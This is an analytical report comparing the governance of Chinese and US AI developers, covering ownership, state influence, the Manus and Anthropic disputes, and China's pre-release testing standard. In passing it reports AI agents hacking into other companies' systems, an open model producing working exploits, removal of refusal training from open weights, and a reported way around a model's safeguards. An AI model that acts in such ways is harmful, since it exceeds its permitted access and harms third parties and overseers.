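# How Chinese AI companies are governed compared with US developers, and what this means for coordination between them

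## Who are the Chinese AI companies, and what does governing them involve?

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The two groups use similar methods and compete for many of the same customers, but they answer to different owners, regulators and political authorities. Chinese developers operate under the party-state, meaning China's government and the Communist Party organisations that direct it, while American developers face investors, courts, federal agencies and state legislatures. These differences matter when someone proposes that developers in both countries keep to the same limits, for instance by testing before release whether a model would help someone make a bioweapon. Whether such a proposal can work depends partly on who the companies are and how close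 they are in capability.

### The companies

China's large internet platforms already had money, customers and data centres when they began working on AI, and AI is one of several businesses for each of them. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance created the video app TikTok, Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat, and Baidu runs a search engine and makes the Ernie models.

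The start-ups have little to sell except their models. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model alarmed investors so much that the American chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax is another popular developer. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, in 2019. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by mid-July, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements.

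Shanghai AI Laboratory belongs to a different type, the state-backed research institute. It develops models of its own and also works on AI safety.

The field is wider than this list. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters (the learned numerical settings inside a model) since the start of 2025, against four American ones. The count leaves out American companies that keep their large models private, so it reflects publishing habits more than strength. Still, an arrangement that covered only the best-known start-ups would miss most of those 15. The number may fall, as *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference, describes far fewer models on the exhibition floor than the hundred or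 so a year earlier.

The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), Meta, and SpaceX's AI division (xAI before SpaceX acquired it). They are much richer than their Chinese counterparts. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

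### How far apart they are

Most estimates of the capability gap compare models that anyone can download with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Because the best downloadable models are Chinese, this comparison is also a rough measure of the gap between Chinese and US models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best downloadable model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

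Other estimates run higher:

- About four months on average since January 2026, in a May analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, and six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October.
- Four to seven months, from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- About six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, which CAISI found similar overall to an OpenAI model of December 2025.
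- About eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, again from CAISI (2026).

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus scored 60.7%.

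It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. The British institute estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by that measure it has narrowed, but Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. All of these figures cover only released models, and developers in both countries may have better ones that are not public.

The gap in compute, the processing power for training and running models, is far larger. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, holds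 the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese AI companies stay within months of the leaders despite having so little compute, partly because they use chips outside China. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which the labs reach through offshore partners. Counting compute by location leaves out these offshore chips. Companies also use smuggled chips, which supply perhaps a third of China's total compute by Epoch AI's median estimate, though the range is very wide. US chip controls have also pushed Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only the parts of the model relevant to a query.

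### Why most of them give their models away

A developer that releases open weights publishes the numerical settings a model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run or modify it on their own hardware. Strictly defined, open source also requires information about the training data. None of the 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, met that standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Not everyone who downloads an open-weight model has the hardware to use it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips.

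Releasing a model's weights matters for governance because it is irreversible. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for the copies other people run. Users can also strip out the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so CAISI treats its measurements of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Evidence of this danger came in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

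Leaders of the Chinese labs give mostly business and reputational reasons for releasing models openly, and their researchers gave much the same reasons before the current generation of models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that open release earned a lab credibility in the global AI community and attracted outside developers who improved and spread its models. Each success then put pressure on rivals. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, but Baidu released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025.

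Text models earn little inside China, so the labs also look abroad for growth. Offering free downloads is a cheap way to enter markets where customers might hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company. This approach has attracted users. Seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware. The approach looks weaker as a source of income, because any cloud company can host an open model and undercut its maker. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the units of text in which providers bill) for one model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

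The state has encouraged openness, and Meinhardt and colleagues give its support much of the credit, but not all of it. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models, and described Alibaba's decision to keep certain models closed as commercial. Yet in July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering export restrictions on the country's most advanced models. Open weights are a current strategy that either the companies or the government could drop.

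### Three layers of governance

"Governing" an AI company can mean at least three things, and arguments about China often run them together.

Governance includes control of the company, meaning who owns it, who appoints its managers, and who can pressure them without a written rule. DeepSeek, for example, is now partly state-owned.

China and the United States also differ in what the state requires of AI companies. China has had binding national rules for recommendation algorithms since 2022, for synthetic voices and faces since early 2023, for public generative AI services since August 2023 and for the labelling of AI-made content since September 2025 (Mint, 2026). The main federal framework for AI risk in the United States is voluntary, but the federal government still has power over its companies. Jernite and colleagues point out that because access to leading American models runs through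 a handful of firms, a procurement rule, a contract dispute or a national-security designation aimed at one or two of them can affect the whole industry.

The remaining layer is what a company agrees to with rival developers, foreign governments or outside testers. Agreements described as voluntary may not be entirely voluntary in either country, because a company has reasons to sign when the official asking can also hurt it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments under an industry alliance that a government ministry guides. In September 2026, American executives signed a safety accord at the White House.

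Knowing the answer at one layer tells you little about the others. Knowing that the government owns shares in a lab doesn't tell you which tests the lab runs. A company can also satisfy its regulator while doing little about severe risks. People close to China's regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that chemical or biological misuse gets much less attention.

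Five government bodies recur in all of this:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and public AI services. A company needs its clearance, called registration, before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. It is the ministry behind the alliance that gathered the 17 signatures.
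- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planning agency.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's export controls, and so would be the likely administrator of any limit on sending models abroad.
- CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, tests models for capabilities that threaten national security. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since President Trump ordered the executive branch to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

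CAISI is the obvious American partner for any joint testing with China, but its mandate would make that awkward. According to a page on the center from NIST, its parent agency, CAISI is also responsible for evaluating "adversary" systems for backdoors and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

### What an arrangement can ask for

Agreements on AI safety differ enormously in what they cost a company. From least to most demanding, an arrangement may ask it to:

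1. Sign a statement. The White House accord is an example. The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it, as did OpenAI's president, and Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and "morally binding". Its text promises internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and independent board committees. Until the companies set these up, they have given only their signatures.
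2. Publish a safety plan. Such a plan, or frontier safety framework, sets out how the developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses set thresholds. Outsiders can then compare conduct with the plan, although the company chooses the thresholds.
3. Report incidents. The company has to tell a regulator, a rival or a foreign government about its own failures, such as the cases in 2026 in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked into other companies' systems. Everyone involved first has to agree on what counts as an incident. Participants in a session at the Shanghai conference proposed a shared vocabulary and reporting format for this purpose.
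4. Admit outside testers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).
5. Withhold or delay a model. Here the company gives up sales, and perhaps its place in the race, because of a risk that may never materialise.

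Open weights change the last two demands. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. But a tester does need the company's consent to get access before release, which is the only time a bad result could keep the weights from spreading.

Delaying a release puts a follower further behind, but it can make a leader lose its lead. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Holding it back for three months would have widened that gap to about five months. If Anthropic had instead delayed Claude Fable 5.1, the model Kimi matched, by three months while Moonshot kept to its schedule, the Chinese model would have reached the public almost four weeks before the American one.

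## Who controls a Chinese AI company?

In both China and the US, a company's managers formally decide whether to hold back a model. Their freedom to do so depends on who can replace or overrule them, and on who pays for their computing. The Chinese state has some power in each of these areas, mostly without owning the company.

### Founders, boards and state shareholders

Founders and their colleagues still run most of China's large AI companies. Robin Li's shares in Baidu carry ten votes each, which gives Li far more say than an ordinary investor with the same stake. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company that held a little under a quarter of the shares in 2025.

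*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a working paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines the Chinese state as an investor in AI companies, a regulator and a customer. It draws on company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, plus case studies and a few interviews. Cheng and Lim found that the state's shareholdings averaged 6.17% across 15 firms that the science ministry had named "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019.

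| Company | Main business | State-held equity, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Video surveillance | 41.6% |
| Yitu | Facial recognition | 23.72% |
| Ping An | Financial services | 13.43% |
| iFlytek | Speech technology | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 | Internet security | 0.56% |
| Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and six others | Various | 0 |

Hikvision accounts for much of the average, and the other 14 firms average about 3.6%. The paper's text is less accurate than its table. It counts only three firms with state equity and calls Hikvision majority state-owned, although the state's stake is 41.6%. The list also predates the current generation of AI companies and omits DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai.

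A minority shareholder can still have a formal role in advising on a company's strategy. When a subsidiary of China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, it promised not to increase its holding without the controlling shareholders' consent. In return, iFlytek created a strategic committee under its board, and China Mobile nominates at least one member. The committee advises on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities.

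Two state entities hold 5.29% and 2.58% of Ping An. The chairman of the larger shareholder, who is also its Communist Party secretary, sits on Ping An's board and strategy committee. Cheng and Lim treat this as real influence because Ping An reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions in 2024. That is weak evidence, since the statement covers every member and doesn't show that the state's director had more influence than the others.

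### Special management shares

Some very small stakes, known as golden shares, carry more power than these. A state-affiliated investor buys about 1% of a company and receives rights that an ordinary 1% stake would not bring, such as a veto over the direction of investment or the choice of executives. The Communist Party proposed these shares in 2013, as "special management shares", for state media companies that were being restructured, and the state has since extended the idea to private internet companies.

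Cheng and Lim report that a fund under the CAC, China's internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Similarly, in 2021 an investor owned by state entities, including a CAC-backed fund, took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries, and filled one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

None of this appears in the table, because Cheng and Lim counted equity in the listed parent company wherever there was one. A zero therefore means they found no state ownership in the parent, but the state could still have a veto in the subsidiary that holds the Chinese licences.

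### Party committees and political posts

The Communist Party's charter requires a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and China's Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company the charter gives it the weaker role of carrying out party policy and supervising compliance with the law. A party committee at a private lab therefore has no legal power to dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. Managers still have reason to listen to it, because the party also appoints the officials who regulate the company.

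Founders have political ties of their own. Robin Li, Tencent's Pony Ma and JD.com's Liu Qiangdong have all held seats in the national legislature or the advisory body that meets alongside it. An earlier study that Cheng and Lim cite found that only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the party-state.

These posts also give executives a way to lobby. Li used his to press for rules that would speed up the commercial use of driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Ma has submitted more than 50 proposals on the digital economy. A seat in the legislature is therefore poor evidence of who is influencing whom.

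### Contracts, subsidies and informal instructions

The state is a large customer for AI, especially in policing and city management, and a company that depends on those sales has reason to keep officials happy. Revenue at SenseTime, which makes facial recognition systems, fell 10.6% in 2023 as income from city projects shrank and public contracts went unpaid.

Many researchers have argued that the companies also receive surveillance data through this work and can use it to train commercial products. Cheng and Lim examined two contracts that count against the idea that public customers routinely give the data away. Yitu's contract with a railway police bureau required it to hand over the source code of the system it built, return all data and delete its own copies. Huawei's contract for cloud services in Sichuan province set a penalty of 30% of the contract value for breaking similar terms.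 Two contracts can't settle the question for the whole industry, and Cheng and Lim accept that undisclosed deals may exist.

Subsidies reach more companies. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes city programmes that refund part of what a company spends on computing, with a higher rate for Chinese chips. In Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, a company that spends 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) gets back 4 million if it uses domestic chips and 3 million if it doesn't. Hangzhou refunds 30% for domestic chips and 20% for others. Sun argues that engineers gradually fit their models and working methods to the subsidised hardware, until switching becomes too expensive. The government then doesn't need to order companies to use domestic chips, because they are already the cheapest choice.

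This argument fits smaller companies better than the leading ones. Yizhuang caps its ordinary refund at 20 million yuan (under $3 million) per company, which is little for a company training a frontier model. If the leading labs still train their best models on Nvidia chips abroad, as Graylin and colleagues heard, a discount on Chinese hardware gives the government little leverage over them.

Officials can also simply tell a company what they want. This influence is the hardest to study because phone calls and meetings rarely leave a public record. Cheng and Lim think companies often anticipate official wishes and change their research plans or data practices before anyone asks. They also cite a study of 6,541 annual observations of Chinese companies, which found that spending on entertainment and donations rose when local leaders changed. Companies evidently value their relationships with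 local leaders, but the spending figures can't show what officials ask for in return.

### Arms of the state, or bargaining partners?

Cheng and Lim describe a relationship between private Chinese companies and the state in which both sides want things and make concessions. They reject the common view that these companies are arms of the state and that their formal independence means little. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in both China and the US have become co-regulators, and that they exploit differences between local and central authorities to advance their own interests.

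The best evidence for bargaining comes from cities competing for investment. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on liability for autonomous vehicles. Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis there by 2024, and one collided with a pedestrian that year. Meituan, a delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 but got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. JD.com tested delivery drones across Shaanxi province with the provincial government's permission a year before the national regulator made the project an official pilot.

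In all three cases the company got far ahead of national rules, which it would not have done if it merely took orders. But the local government wanted the same thing as the company, and the central government had not yet objected. The cases therefore don't show what happens when a company wants something that the central government opposes on security grounds.

I expect the bargaining view to hold for ordinary commercial questions but not for national security ones. A safety agreement with American developers would probably count as a national security question.

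### The National Intelligence Law

People who see the companies as arms of the state often point to the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to help with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs the agencies' work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

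Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend. In 2018 two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun submitted a declaration to the US communications regulator on behalf of Huawei. They argued that Chinese law gives the government no power to make an equipment maker plant backdoors, and that the duties don't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. On this reading, the phrase "in accordance with law" limits the government, because an agency needs a specific legal basis for what it asks.

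Donald Clarke, an expert on Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording matters much less than the declaration assumed. Chinese courts don't stop the security agencies from exceeding their powers, so nobody would enforce the legal limits if a company received an improper request. A Chinese parent company can also instruct its foreign subsidiary, whether or not the statute applies there. Clarke's argument is more convincing about what a company could refuse in practice, and it also means that repealing Article 7 would change very little.

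For AI, the risk depends on how customers use the model. Customers who send questions to a service in China give data to a company covered by the law. They can avoid this by running open weights on their own servers, although an agency could still ask the developer to alter the model before release.

American companies also have to help intelligence agencies, but they can contest the demand before a judge. Yahoo contested surveillance directives in 2007 by refusing to comply, and lost its appeal in a secret court the following year.

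### The Manus case

The clearest example of the Chinese government overruling a private AI company is Butterfly Effect, which makes Manus, an agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Xiao Hong founded the company in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, and the next month the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin Global (2026).

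Manus then left China, moving its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore in mid-2025 and laying off others. Sun considers it about as detached from the Chinese state as a Chinese-founded AI company could be, because it ran on American models such as Anthropic's Claude and sold subscriptions around the world.

Meta bought the company in late December 2025 for about $2 billion ($2.5 billion in some reports) and committed to ending the startup's remaining operations in China. Chinese authorities soon began reviewing the sale under rules on technology exports and investment. In March 2026 they summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, then barred both from leaving the country, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Mint's *Meta preparing to unwind $2.5 billion Manus acquisition*.

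On 27 April the NDRC, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to undo it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes a one-line statement. The order came from the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and it gave no reasons.

China's jurisdiction over a Singapore company was not obvious. According to Mint, the authorities argued that engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which was still a Chinese firm, had built the early versions of Manus. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order refers to the Manus "project" and names no legal entity. It concluded that moving a company's seat abroad offers no protection if its founders, core technology or research still have ties to China.

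By then the deal was hard to reverse. Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and investors including Tencent and Benchmark had received their money. Meta said the transaction had complied fully with the law, but it followed the order. From the start of June it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told users in August that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some data created since the sale.

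Beijing intervened in the sale of Manus after it had closed, even though little was at stake technically. Manus had built a popular product on top of other companies' models. A lab that trains its own frontier models should expect at least as much attention.

### Limits on foreign travel

Xiao and Ji were under investigation when they were banned from leaving the country, but reports since 2025 describe wider limits on AI staff. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

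The advice seems to have become a requirement. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). China has long held the passports of academics and state-company executives (Fortune, 2026), so the reported change is the extension of travel controls to private companies.

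If the report is right, officials can decide which Chinese researchers attend a safety meeting in London or San Francisco. They could also quietly keep a researcher from attending by leaving a request unanswered.

### Who controls the American developers

American developers have no party committees, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty legally protects a board that delays a profitable model. It doesn't force the board to delay, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

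Anthropic and OpenAI have each added another layer of control. Anthropic created a trust in 2023 whose members have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and held about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

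Formal powers like these can fail when investors and staff resist. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Control of Meta is less uncertain because Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, giving him a majority of the votes.

The US government has also begun to take stakes in private companies. In 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel and a golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. Neither company develops frontier AI models. In 2026, however, the government showed that it can overrule a frontier developer without owning a stake in it.

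### Two US actions against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

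Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it said the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear statutory process.

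The government and Anthropic negotiated an agreement in which Anthropic accepted additional guardrails. In late June, the government allowed access to Mythos 5 again for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

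The other dispute was about how the military could use Claude. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the service.

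Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Formal designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March under two statutes.

These actions have much in common with the Manus order. In each case a government invoked national security, gave few reasons at first and imposed heavy costs on a private company. The US also used the threat of one penalty to demand a change in a contract, which is close to what people mean by informal pressure in China.

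### What a company can do about an order

The main difference is what happened next. Anthropic sued in two courts, and got two answers.

On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. One of the statutes defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge held that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not meet that definition. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

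On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

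A company has much less recourse under American law against an order like the one of 12 June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. That may be one reason Anthropic negotiated.

Chinese companies can sue government agencies too, under the Administrative Litigation Law. But that law excludes decisions that another statute makes final, and the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Meta and Manus therefore had no real way to challenge the NDRC in court. No leading Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have sued a central ministry over a security order. Companies usually comply and negotiate, as Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group did in 2020, when regulators stopped its share sale days after Jack Ma criticised them in a speech.

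US courts also defer heavily to the government on foreign investment. A president's decision to block a deal on security grounds is exempt from judicial review. But after President Obama ordered the Chinese-owned company Ralls to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, an appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Xiaomi, one of China's 15 national champions, sued the US Defense Department in January 2021 for listing it as a Chinese military company. It won an injunction in March and was off the list by the end of May.

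## What must developers do before releasing a model in each country?

Governments rarely step in against a single company as they did with Manus and Anthropic. Most models are released under standing rules, which differ greatly between China and the United States. A Chinese company has to pass tests before it offers a chatbot to the public, mostly on politics, discrimination and other prohibited content. A large American developer has to publish how it handles catastrophic risks, but no state government tests the model before release.

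Suppose a Chinese company has built a general-purpose chatbot that generates text and images, and wants to launch it in China and then in California.

### Applying for registration

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies have to register any of these services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes every general chatbot. The rules don't cover research models, tools for a company's own staff, or services sold only abroad.

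The application goes to the CAC's provincial office. It contains a safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the file and can try the chatbot before passing the application to the CAC in Beijing. A developer that builds an app on another company's registered model follows a shorter local procedure.

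The safety assessment is most of the work. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should cover. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the standard with help from companies that now have to meet it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax.

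The standard is formally a recommendation, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. But its stated purpose is to support registration, and a company that ignored it would have little chance of approval. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Wall Street Journal that such standards are effectively rules, according to Mint.

### Checks on the training data

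The company starts by sampling each source, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, before collecting anything from it. If more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or harmful, the company cannot collect from that source. After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. The standard sets no sample size for these checks. If the company samples 1,000 posts from a discussion forum, it can use the forum only if no more than 50 of them are illegal or harmful.

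The company in this example then filters all the data it has collected, and the filtered data must pass separate checks. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each content type, and at least 96% must be clean. For the company's texts and pictures, that means checking 4,000 of each, with up to 160 bad items allowed in each set. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

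The Journal's report applies the 96% mark to single sources, but a source can fall slightly below that mark and still be acceptable, such as a forum with 4.5% bad posts. If 4.5% of the whole set of texts were still bad after filtering, however, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 180 bad items and the company would probably fail.

"Bad" here means anything on a list of risks in the standard's appendix:

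- Eight types concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement or leaking trade secrets.
- Seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. These apply to the chatbot's answers but not to its training data.

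None of the 31 types explicitly covers helping users with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. Some answers that give such help would fall under national security or the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but the company doesn't have to test for them separately.

The standard also requires companies to get people's consent before training on their personal information. Companies that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it was unclear how far anyone could enforce the stricter provisions, because companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

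### The question bank and the refusal tests

Next the company tests what the chatbot produces. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be free of the listed risks.

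The chatbot also has to refuse the right questions. One question bank contains at least 500 that it should refuse, and another contains at least 500 that it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | What the mark allows |
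|---|---|---|---|
| Single data source | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or harmful | 50 bad items in 1,000 |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 per content type | At least 96% clean | 160 bad items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% clean | 20,000 bad items in a million |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 bad answers |
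| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

A chatbot can pass the 1,000-question test while getting every question on one subject wrong, because the 90% mark applies to all the answers together. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern trade secrets, about ten will be in the sample. The chatbot could get all ten wrong and still pass, as long as it got no more than 90 others wrong.

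The company writes the test questions and marks the answers, but it can also commission an outside assessment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Journal found that specialised agencies help companies prepare for the test.

### Labels, launch and what follows

The company must also label what its chatbot makes. It must show users that a text or picture came from AI and put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label after accepting responsibility for labelling it, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

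After launch, the company needs staff to monitor the service. It has to detect illegal inputs and suspend users who enter them repeatedly. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, using a setting no more than four clicks away. After an important update, the company has to repeat its safety assessment internally.

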